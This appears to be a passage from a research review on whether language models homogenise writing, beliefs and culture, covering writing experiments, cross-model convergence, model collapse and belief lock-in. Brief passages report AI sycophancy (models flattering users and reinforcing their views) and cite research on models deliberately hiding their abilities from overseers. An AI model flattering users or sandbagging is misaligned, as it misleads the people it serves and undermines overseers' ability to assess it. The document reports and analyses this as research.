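The preprint does not list cultural homogenisation among the effects of deceptive AI. The journal version's abstract gives fraud, election tampering and loss of control as examples of risks, and mentions neither homogenisation nor polarisation. The argument about imitation still gives reason to worry about sameness. If millions of people consult a model that repeats one popular misconception, some who held other beliefs, including correct ones, may adopt it, which would make their beliefs more alike and less accurate.

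Imitation alone would not reduce variety. Suppose that 60% of writers trace a dish to Naples and 40% to Rome. A perfect imitator would answer "Naples" in 60% of conversations, so its users would hear the same mix of opinions as in the text it imitates. Variety falls only if the model gives the more common answer more often than writers do, for instance 95% of the time. Anyone who argues that imitation leads to sameness therefore has to explain why models narrow the range.

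In *A Theory of Information, Variation*, Ghafouri (2025) attributes homogenisation to the technology, describing AI as a "prism" whose architecture reduces variance and moves output towards the statistical mean. As people increasingly defer to AI, this narrowing spreads to information, creative work and culture. Ghafouri regards homogenisation as only the first stage of a more complicated process.

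USC Dornsife (2026), a college of the University of Southern California, uses the phrase "cultural homogenization" in its account of an opinion piece by its researchers. The researchers use it to describe how chatbots may nudge people towards similar ways of communicating and reasoning. Yalda Daryani, the lead author, says AI is now shaping what sounds polite or clear and what counts as a good answer. This worry is broader than the one about misconceptions, since a model can make people's writing more alike while getting every fact right.

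Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues put more of the blame on training in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), a working draft led from the University of Toronto. They note that models' output is often less varied than their training data. Preference training and safety training then suppress answers that score badly, leaving those that people see as helpful and uncontroversial. A newer method rewards models for reaching results that a program can verify. This makes their reasoning more consistent but may leave fewer ways to reach a valid answer.

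What developers can do depends on whether the architecture or the training narrows the range of answers. If it is the training, they could reward variety. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think this would help, but would make the answers somewhat less consistent and safe. They also accept that some standardisation is useful, because people need to understand one another.

### Sameness and reinforcement as separate risks

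Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven ways AI could weaken democratic institutions. The first two are belief homogenisation and belief reinforcement, which they argue can happen together.

The 2023 argument is that AI would cause belief homogenisation by narrowing public debate, not by converting whole populations to one ideology. It draws on research about news media, which found that coverage persuades people only modestly but has more influence on which issues they notice and how they describe them. For example, campaigners on both sides of a housing dispute might use the same chatbot, which usually attributes high rents to a shortage of new buildings. They might still disagree about where to build, but both sides might overlook tenants' rights and empty homes.

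Newspapers can frame issues too, but their rivals can criticise them in public. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that a chatbot's framing is harder to detect and correct because its conversations are private. Their argument is plausible for individual conversations, but the audits described earlier show that researchers can find general patterns by sending models many questions.

They also consider the objection that competition will make models more original, because AI companies want systems that can make scientific discoveries. They agree that this pressure exists but expect it to be weak in government communications, legal work, finance and everyday conversation, where people often prefer safe, predictable language.

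Belief reinforcement concerns the individual. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues predict that people will become less willing to revise their existing views, and say that this need not lead to radicalisation, whereas Park and colleagues predicted more extreme affiliations. Someone who rates their support for a policy at 70 out of 100 may give the same rating after a month of agreeable conversations yet be much harder to persuade, a change that an experiment measuring only the rating would miss.

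Earlier research on media gives some reason to doubt that deceptive AI would divide society. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that fears about "filter bubbles", in which algorithms show people only what they already believe, were overstated, and that people are less politically segregated online than in their face-to-face social networks. They think chatbots could have a larger effect because they can answer a person's particular doubts, adapt to that person and, with long-term memory, become more accommodating over time.

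Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues support their claim about the power of personalisation with a study of 900 participants, in which GPT-4's arguments won more agreement when it had demographic information about the person. But that study is about persuasion, and a model that can find the right argument for someone could also use it to challenge their views. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, suggesting that an assistant could put opposing arguments in terms that appeal to the user's values, or point out where the user is too certain.

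They expect reinforcement to become a problem for society under three conditions:

- AI assistants replace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement.
- Long-term memory and personalisation become common.
- Companies have more to gain from keeping users than from correcting them.

The last condition is partly a prediction about how companies will behave. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, which shows that a company may act against flattery when it becomes obvious. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that the withdrawal addressed only part of the behaviour and left the underlying training incentives in place.

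### Which mechanisms the authors emphasise

Sycophancy plays the largest role in Park and colleagues' 2023 predictions. They link it to persistent false beliefs, polarisation and enfeeblement. They link imitation mainly to false beliefs and to the education divide, the latter through worse answers for less educated users.

Chen and colleagues give sycophancy a similar place in their 2025 survey. They sort the risks of AI deception into five levels and consider the higher levels harder to detect and reverse. The second level covers the effects of long interactions on users, including lasting false beliefs, polarisation and widening gaps between social groups. The fourth includes the loss of trust in institutions, and the fifth includes AI systems that hide their abilities from human overseers.

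Their survey adds little evidence for the social predictions. They support the finding about left-wing and right-wing prompts with a different paper from the one Park and colleagues cite. They appear to have confused the two meanings of "sandbagging", because the research they cite for unequal answers by education is about models that deliberately hide their abilities. They also cite research in which models with political leanings influenced voters' preferences. That is a reason to worry about political influence, but a model that moves voters on both sides towards its own position may bring them closer together.

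Unlike the other two papers, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat sameness separately from reinforcement. They describe both as side effects of the methods developers use to make models safe and helpful. Their seven risks do not include an education gap.

### A toy model of flattery and a common pull

A little arithmetic shows how flattery and sameness could act on the same people. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that political views lie on a scale from −1 on the left to +1 on the right, and that after using a chatbot a person with view x moves to

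x + a(x − μ) + b(m − x).

Here μ is the average view in the population and m is the chatbot's own position. Flattery, with strength a, pushes people further from the average on whichever side they began. The common pull, with strength b, draws everyone towards m. When we subtract one group's new position from the other's, μ and m cancel out, so the distance between the groups is multiplied by 1 + a − b.

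Take two groups of equal size at −0.4 and +0.4, so that μ = 0, and a chatbot slightly to the right of centre, with m = 0.1. Let a = 0.10 and b = 0.25:

- The left-wing group moves to −0.4 − 0.04 + 0.125 = −0.315.
- The right-wing group moves to 0.4 + 0.04 − 0.075 = +0.365.

The distance falls from 0.80 to 0.68, even though the chatbot flattered both groups. If we swap the two strengths, so that a = 0.25 and b = 0.10, the groups move to −0.45 and +0.47 and the distance grows to 0.92. If a and b are equal, everyone moves by the same amount in the same direction, so the distance stays at 0.80.

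Evidence of flattery is therefore not enough to predict polarisation. Researchers also need to know how strongly the chatbot draws both sides towards one position, and whether flattery pushes people outwards. A chatbot that only agrees with users might leave their positions unchanged, in which case *a* would be zero. It might still harden their views, but this model can't represent that because it includes only their positions.

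The model is also unsuitable for long forecasts. If the distance grew by 15% in each of ten rounds, it would reach about 3.2, which is impossible because the ends of the scale are only 2 apart.

On a single scale, if a and b are the same for everyone, views must either spread out or draw together. But a and b can differ between politics and style. People often reveal their politics in a question, so a flattering chatbot can match them. They seldom say what sentence length or tone they prefer, so most get the chatbot's usual style.

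If a = 0.25 and b = 0.10 for politics, while a = 0.02 and b = 0.25 for style, political distance grows by 15% and stylistic distance shrinks by 23%. Two campaigners could write to their council demanding opposite policies in the same courteous tone, with their points in the same order.

If a chatbot answers according to a user's background rather than the user's own view, as in the 2022 persona test, it can make people within each political camp more alike while moving the camps further apart. For example, two left-wing users might start at −0.2 and −0.6, and a chatbot might give both of them a standard left-wing view at −0.6. If each moves a quarter of the way towards it, they end at −0.3 and −0.6. The distance between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3, and their average moves from −0.4 to −0.45. If the same happens in mirror image on the right, the distance between the camps' averages grows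 from 0.8 to 0.9.

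## Whether writing with AI makes people's work more alike

Researchers can test whether AI pulls people in the same direction more easily in writing than in politics, because they can give many people the same topic, let some of them use a language model, and compare the texts. Most experiments since 2023 have found that people write more alike when they use a model, but the effect depends on the model and how it helps them.

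### Essays written with two kinds of model

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 native English speakers with experience of writing or copyediting to write argumentative essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, and one with InstructGPT, which had also been trained on human feedback. When the writer pressed a key, the model offered five continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. Each model supplied about a third of the final text in the essays written with it.

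The experiment produced 300 essays, ten on each of ten topics in each condition. Padmakumar and He had another model reduce every essay to its key points, then scored each essay by how similar its points were, on average, to those of the other essays on the same topic. The scores averaged 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. By this measure, essays written with InstructGPT were about 8% more alike than those written alone. The difference between GPT-3 and no model was small enough to be due to chance.

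The researchers used keystroke records to separate what people typed from what the models supplied. The phrases people typed themselves were as varied as those in essays written without a model. InstructGPT's text was more repetitive, and "selfish to pursue risky sports" appeared 11 times in the essays written with it. The five continuations it offered at a time also resembled each other more than GPT-3's did (0.20 against 0.11).

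The writers used the models only briefly, so the experiment can't show whether people's own style changes after months of use. The two models may also have differed in ways other than their training on feedback.

### Better stories that resembled each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. Some wrote alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had received ideas from AI.

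When writers could see up to five AI ideas, their stories scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (how suitable and publishable they were). Writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained the most, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured this with cosine similarity, a score close to 1 when two texts are very similar and close to 0 when they have little in common. They compared each story with the average of the others in its group and multiplied the score by 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points for writers offered one idea and 0.72 points for those offered up to five. Each increase is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in scores among people writing alone.

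Raters judged each story separately, so they could rate a plot as novel without knowing that other writers had used a similar one. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower choice of stories.

The study's design left little room for variety, because all the ideas on a topic came from the same one-sentence prompt and writers could not change it or reply to the model. The effect might be weaker in longer stories, where a three-sentence idea gives less guidance.

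*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a finding by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski that ideas people generated with ChatGPT were more alike than ideas people generated without it. It also cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. That ratio compares essays by people with essays by a model, so it probably overstates the effect on people who only use a model for help.

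### Indian and American writers

If a model's usual style comes from one culture, people from other cultures have to change their writing more to match it. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. The participants wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

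The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores typically vary). Texts also grew more alike within each country, but by less (0.26 standard deviations in India and 0.33 in the United States).

To find out whose writing was shifting, the researchers compared writers in each country who used AI with writers in the other country who did not. Indians using AI came closer to the Americans' unaided writing by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans using AI came closer to the Indians' by 0.12.

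The researchers also trained a program to predict each writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% without AI to 83.5% with it, and from 82.9% to 60% for the emails alone. Always guessing "India" would have been right about 55% of the time, since 36 of the 65 people using AI were Indian. The emails written with AI, which did not mention food or festivals, therefore contained little that the program could use to identify the writer's country. Better grammar does not seem to explain the change, because AI reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts for writers from both countries.

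The AI's first suggestions were Western examples, always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. When Indian participants wrote about Diwali without AI, they often described its religious meaning and rituals, such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi. With AI, they wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which are part of Diwali but also of many other festivals.

It is less clear whether AI changed what people chose to write about. Three Indian participants using AI named sushi as their favourite food, while none did without it. The share who wrote about Christmas rose only from 12.5% to 13.9%. The study's statistical tests also make its results look too certain, because they treat nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent when all the pairs come from 118 people. The overall pattern is still credible, because the similarity scores, the guessing program's results and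 the texts themselves all support it.

### Experiments with newer models

The models in these experiments are now old. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) used more recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.6. Participants wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one with no AI, with one general assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles. AI help improved the essays, and ideas varied more among writers with two assistants than among those with one.

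So even with a 2026 model, the way people receive help affects how varied their ideas are. The comparison between one assistant and two does not show that people with two had ideas as varied as they would have had without AI.

A study of fiction had more mixed results. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote the openings of novels. With a basic prompt, newer and more capable models did not produce notably more varied texts than older ones. Yet within each genre, the AI texts were on average more varied than texts by human authors. They did not cover quite the same range, so a collection of AI fiction could be varied and still leave out some kinds of writing that people produce. The experiment had no human users, so it did not test what happens when an author works with a model.

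*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users. They mainly show that AI can reduce variety, and are less useful for predicting when it will.

### Similar answers from different models

People could avoid a single model's habits by using different chatbots, but only if the chatbots give different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model, using settings that allow a lot of randomness.

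In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in advertisements for phone cases. Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a page about wealth and self-help.

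Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores overstate how similar the answers are. Two metaphors about time will share vocabulary and length even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. *Artificial Hivemind* compared its scores only with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe this range as a guide to the scale, not a matched comparison.

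For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request. Half of these pairs had similarity scores above roughly 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains under the stricter comparison, but a score of 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea.

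The metaphors about time illustrate both points. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups of answers, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label each answer in a set from 43 of the original models, and 90.2% mentioned a river while 3.3% mentioned weaving. The rest contained many rare comparisons. In a new set from 15 later models, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Time also had some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, so it is a poor guide to the others.

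Neither team knows how often people would choose a river. The comparison goes back to the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so a model that used it constantly might be imitating human writing faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Kumar and colleagues had a related problem in a mathematics experiment, where only 315 of 614 recruits passed the checks for attention and authenticity. If people in a control group that isn't supposed to use AI secretly use chatbots, both groups will contain AI text, and the experiment will probably underestimate the effect of AI.

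### Why models repeat themselves

A model trained only to imitate text should reproduce the variety in that text, not reduce it. Consistent with this, Padmakumar and He found that essays written with GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, were not significantly more alike than essays written without AI.

Training on human feedback can then make common answers even more common. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 50% of its answers and to each of five other things in 10%. Two users would get the same comparison 30% of the time (0.5² + 5 × 0.1²). If the training quadruples the weight of "river", its share rises to 80% and each of the others falls to 4%. Two users would then get the same comparison about 65% of the time, although the model could still produce all six.

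Raters may make a model's answers more alike by preferring what is familiar, but this explanation is less certain. Padmakumar and He found that the model trained on feedback produced less varied output, but they did not test why. Raters usually see two answers to one prompt, so they cannot penalise a metaphor for appearing in thousands of other conversations. Unusual answers may also divide raters. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements on each of many answers and found that reward models matched these judgements less well when people's tastes differed. A reward model gives each answer one score, so an answer that some people love and others dislike may lose to one that nearly everyone finds acceptable.

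The effect on society depends on how many people use the same models. A friend who advises one writer influences only a few texts, while a popular chatbot can influence the writing of millions of people. Switching to a rival chatbot helps only to the extent that its answers differ. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different companies may resemble each other because they were trained on data from the same sources or on text written by other models, but they say the causes remain unclear.

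### What the review by Sourati and colleagues documents

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) brings together research on language, perspective (people's beliefs, values and ways of interpreting events) and reasoning. It illustrates differences in reasoning with a study in which children from the Menominee, a Native American people, often grouped animals by shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category.

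The review's evidence is strongest on language and weakest on reasoning:

| Area | Examples of what studies have found | What the review warns could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Text from models varies less in style and reveals less about who wrote it | A narrower idea of good writing, with fewer signs of people's own identity |
| Perspective | Models tend to express mainstream Western views, and Indian writers' essays moved towards American ones | People treat the models' way of framing an issue as the normal one |
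| Reasoning | People who brainstorm with ChatGPT produce ideas that are more alike | People adopt the models' step-by-step method and lose other ways of solving problems |

Sourati and colleagues also report that style is becoming less varied on Reddit, in scientific writing and in peer-reviewed journals. They take this as a sign that language models are already changing how people write. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, summarises an analysis led by Sourati of 880,000 texts. That analysis found that style became more uniform and less complex while the core content stayed the same.

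Unlike the experiments, this evidence comes from real writing, but it is harder to interpret. The mix of people who post on Reddit, the topics they discuss and the rules they follow all change over the years. A fall in variety after chatbots became popular fits the experimental results, but it does not show how much of the fall chatbots caused. It also matters whether people have changed how they write or have just pasted in text from a model.

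The review cites research in which people softened their accents or spoke in more socially approved ways when using voice assistants. They may do this so that the device understands them, and still speak to their friends as they always have.

The review's predictions about reasoning go furthest beyond the data. Several of its sources describe how models reason, which may differ from how their users reason. Another found that people who wrote essays with a model remembered less, but that is a separate problem from people becoming more alike. According to the review, researchers lack long-term studies of how sustained use affects thinking. Without them, nobody can say whether people who brainstorm with a chatbot today will have less varied ideas when they later work alone.

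### Prompts, editing and earlier technologies

The most promising way to reduce this sameness is to vary the instructions people give models. In the study of fiction, giving the model an individual author's biography for each text cut the average similarity from 0.682 to 0.580. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots that a model wrote under ten personas. It suggests that sameness may result from giving everyone the same set-up rather than being a fixed property of the technology.

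Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a plain request for a metaphor. One told the model it was a poet known for startling images, and another asked it to think of what most models would write and then avoid it. Under these two prompts, the share of answers built on the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding hard-to-classify answers. The variety of ideas rose from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to about 4, but this increase could be due to chance. Rewording the request clearly made the text more varied, but the benefits for the ideas were less certain.

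Better prompts help only if people use them. Most people would have to know that the answers they got were typical before they tried to change them, and a user of autocomplete may have no way to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that companies could build variety into their products without asking users to do anything. They criticise a passage in *Artificial Hivemind* that calls for solutions in training, because the paper never tested any. Another version of the paper includes both training and the method of selecting words in the solution.

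People might also learn to edit AI text more heavily as they become familiar with its patterns, but no experiment described here followed writers for long enough to test this. Indian participants in the autocomplete experiment changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of their tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans, yet their writing still moved towards the American style. Participants from both countries accepted more suggestions as they went along, from 9.2% in the first third of a task to 15.9% in the last. This is a reason to doubt that editing will increase by itself, though it doesn't prove that people became less careful, since the later suggestions may have been better because the model had more text to work with.

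Earlier technologies standardised language too. Padmakumar and He cite an experiment in which predictive keyboards led people to write shorter image captions with fewer rare words. Sourati and colleagues accept that global communication had begun to reduce linguistic variety before language models existed, so some of the recent decline in variety may continue an older trend. People in control groups who write without AI have also probably used spellcheckers and autocomplete for years.

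Language models can standardise the arguments people make as well as their spelling and word choice, because they can suggest the same points to different writers. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, models supplied about 40% of the key points in a typical essay written with AI.

### How much of this is deception

Very little of this sameness involves deception, even in the broad sense of systematically causing false beliefs. A metaphor about a river or a plot about an ocean voyage is not a claim that could mislead anyone. An accurate but generic account of Diwali may leave out what its author would otherwise have said, but it doesn't give readers false beliefs.

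Writing with AI makes people's work more alike mostly through imitation, training that narrows the range of answers, and many people using the same tools. This doesn't require flattery. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, GPT-4 received no information about the writers, so it could not have tailored its ideas to them.

Repeated content deceives readers when it is false, as with a popular misconception. AI writing can also mislead readers about its author. An admissions officer might take a polished essay as evidence of an applicant's personality when a model supplied the tone. Much of the deception in that case comes from the applicant's decision to hide the help.

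Flattery might preserve some differences, because a model that echoes its users gives different answers to different people. The nearest evidence is a preliminary check by Agarwal and colleagues, in which GPT-4o offered Western suggestions by default but switched to Indian ones once the text gave an Indian context. The Indian and American texts in the experiment still converged, possibly because suggestions appeared from the first few words, before the writer had given much context. A chatbot with a profile of the user could adapt from the start.

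But a model can follow a user's subject or opinion without following the user's style. The Diwali essays were still about the festival but lost much of its detail. A flattering editor might also preserve style by praising a draft and leaving it unchanged when a more critical editor would rewrite it.

None of the writing experiments varied how much the assistant agreed with the writer, so these possibilities remain untested. Researchers could recruit people with opposing opinions and give some an assistant that echoes their views, some one that ignores those views, and some no AI. They would need to measure similarity in opinion and in style separately, because one can rise while the other falls.

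## How AI text could feed back into belief and training

The experiments on writing with AI looked at texts people produced over a short period. If people publish such texts and developers train the next model on them, a small loss of variety could grow. Sourati and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. It has four steps:

1. A model learns from human text and gives common answers more often than people do.
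2. People who consult the model take up some of its answers and phrases.
3. They publish text that they wrote with the model or copied from it, and developers collect that text for training.
4. The next model learns from text in which rare views have become rarer.

Suppose again that 60% of texts trace a dish to Naples and 40% to Rome, and that a model answers "Naples" 95% of the time. If AI text replaces a quarter of the training text in each round, and every new model still answers "Naples" 95% of the time, Rome's share of the training text falls to 31% after one round and 13% after five.

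### AI text on the web

The third step is well under way. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 24% of webpages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central ones, such as Wikimedia. These figures include pages that a model only edited, so they don't measure how many of the web's ideas came from AI.

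In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Across 33 monthly samples, websites were more similar in meaning in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47). They found no significant link between AI text and factual errors or uniformity of style. The correlation does not show that AI caused the similarity, because the topics people publish about may have changed over the same months.

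### Model collapse and knowledge collapse

Model collapse is the degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) summarises experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which rare material disappeared first, partly because a limited sample can miss it. If one text in 1,000 expresses a view, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none that do. Later, the models' output narrowed and no longer resembled the original data. In one experiment with a small model, the ninth generation responded to a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

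Adding human text can prevent this under some conditions. But Peterson also cites a study in which small amounts of synthetic data damaged an image model, and the damage was hard to reverse, even with training on real data.

Knowledge collapse is Peterson's term for a progressive narrowing of the information that people can find and think worth finding. It could happen with a fluent model trained entirely on human text, if people stopped looking elsewhere. Conversely, a badly degraded model might do little harm to human knowledge because people would notice and stop using it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that human knowledge depends on incentives and institutions, so experiments on model collapse are not direct evidence that human knowledge will shrink.

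### Peterson's model of cheap, central knowledge

Peterson represents the truth about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people decide whether to pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or buy nothing. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the 100 most recent samples. People earn more when their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth, which gives them a reason to seek out neglected knowledge. They estimate each source's value from the results of earlier rounds.

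Peterson measures how far public knowledge p is from the truth q with the Hellinger distance,

H(p, q) = √(½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx),

which is 0 when the curves are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. The last distance is about 4.4 times the first, although the paper gives the ratio as 3.2.

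The result depends heavily on how narrow the AI source is. By default, Peterson removes everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, over 40% of the curve. When he cuts at two standard deviations, removing about 5%, the effect is minimal. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. This supports the assumption that models favour the centre, but it doesn't establish where the cut should be.

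The model also assumes that each new generation mistakes existing public knowledge for the full range and searches only within it. A "generation" could be a new cohort of people or a link in a chain of AI systems, such as an AI summary of an AI-written article. Without generations, the tails become thinner but the problem doesn't keep getting worse. The results also depend on the assumptions that the public gives every sample equal weight and that people do not correct for the missing tails. Public knowledge deteriorates less when people quickly learn which source is more valuable.

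People in the model lose part of the range of knowledge without being told anything false, because every AI sample comes from the middle of the true distribution.

### How a population could lock in a false belief

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how people and an AI system could make each other confident in a false belief. In its formal model, users estimate the same unknown number and keep receiving noisy measurements of it. The AI system combines the users' beliefs and reports the result to them. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The system then learns from their more confident beliefs.

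Beliefs lock in when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the system gives each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the system's. The product is the factor by which confidence grows on each trip from the users to the system and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so five trips multiply confidence about a thousandfold. New measurements add confidence at only a steady rate and cannot keep up. Below the threshold, the echo fades and beliefs converge on the truth.

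Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak because, with 100 users, both weights need only exceed 0.1. But this assumes that the weight the system gives each user stays the same as more users join. If the system averaged their beliefs, each user's weight would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that people would have to trust the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows.

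The same formula applies to a chatbot that adapts to one person. If it fully adopts the user's view and the user trusts it as much as themselves, both weights are 1 and the pair is exactly at the threshold. A slight increase in either weight would lock the belief in. A shared system could therefore lock everyone into the same belief, while personalised systems could lock different people into different beliefs.

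Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that summarised those opinions and reported back. In all four simulations, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale. The loop can therefore produce agreement on an extreme view among simulated people, but the design made convergence likely because the researchers told the agents to consult the authority and how much to trust it, and gave them no new evidence about the topics.

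### What the chat logs can show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations that Bisbee and colleagues also used. It covers 167,062 users over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in each conversation, arranged them in a tree of related ideas and focused on the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They counted the users' messages as less diverse when pairs of concepts were closer together in the tree.

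Over the year, diversity on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. In their main test, the researchers looked for a sudden downward turn in the trend when the website switched to a new version of a model, on the theory that new versions had learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, they found a downward turn at all three switches they could examine.

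A gradual change in who used the website would not produce a sudden turn. To rule out other changes in the user base, the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages before and after the switches. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

The test can't separate feedback from changes in what people use the chatbot for. A new version may refuse more political requests or be better at programming, so the same person may ask about different things. Diversity would then fall from the date of the switch even if the new version had learned nothing from users. The regression controls for language, message length and time, but not for the conversation's purpose. The messages also show only what people typed, and someone can stop discussing religion with a chatbot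 without changing their religious beliefs.

Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter the chatbot's answers. Either experiment could show whether repeated answers change beliefs. To test the whole feedback loop, researchers would also have to vary whether the next model was trained on data from those users.

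### When accurate advice reduces learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how AI could cause knowledge to collapse even without giving wrong or narrow answers. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to general medical knowledge. If an AI system gives good advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to make the effort, and the profession loses that contribution. In the paper's model, general knowledge eventually disappears if the advice is accurate enough and people reduce their effort enough in response.

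Kallel and El Louadi express the core of this argument in a simplified equation:

next year's knowledge = (1 − δ) × this year's knowledge + λ × average effort.

Here δ is the share of knowledge lost each year and λ is the knowledge added by each unit of effort. In a steady state, knowledge equals λ × effort / δ, so halving effort eventually halves knowledge. The loss could be greater if people with less general knowledge also found learning less worthwhile.

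Kallel and El Louadi consider the model's crucial unknown to be how sharply people reduce their effort as AI improves, which nobody has yet measured. They cite a study which found that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped working through problems together, or they may have moved the same reasoning into private chats. People could also use the time they save to work on harder problems and so add to public knowledge.

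### What could break the loop

A chatbot can look up documents before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that this produced more varied claims than the model's memory alone, and that the claims from conventional web search tended to be even more varied. The benefit may depend on people continuing to write the documents. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates what happens when the documents include the model's own earlier answers, and finds that the model's responses collapse. Filtering out AI text would not fully solve this. Someone might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write an article about them in their own words, and a detector would pass the article even though the list came from the model.

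Developers could also select their training data by keeping text from before 2022 and favouring central websites, which contain less AI text. But small websites may hold much of the local and unusual knowledge that is at risk, so excluding them could also narrow the data.

Corrections can also spread through the loop, which would weaken the lock-in of common errors that Park and colleagues predicted. Suppose "Naples" is wrong and developers change the AI so that it gives that answer in 10% of conversations instead of 95%. If AI text again replaces a quarter of the training text, the share of texts with the error falls from 60% to 48% in one round. Dolezal and colleagues found that errors did not rise with AI text, which is somewhat reassuring. But they measured the overall error rate, which could hold steady while the same few errors spread to more websites.

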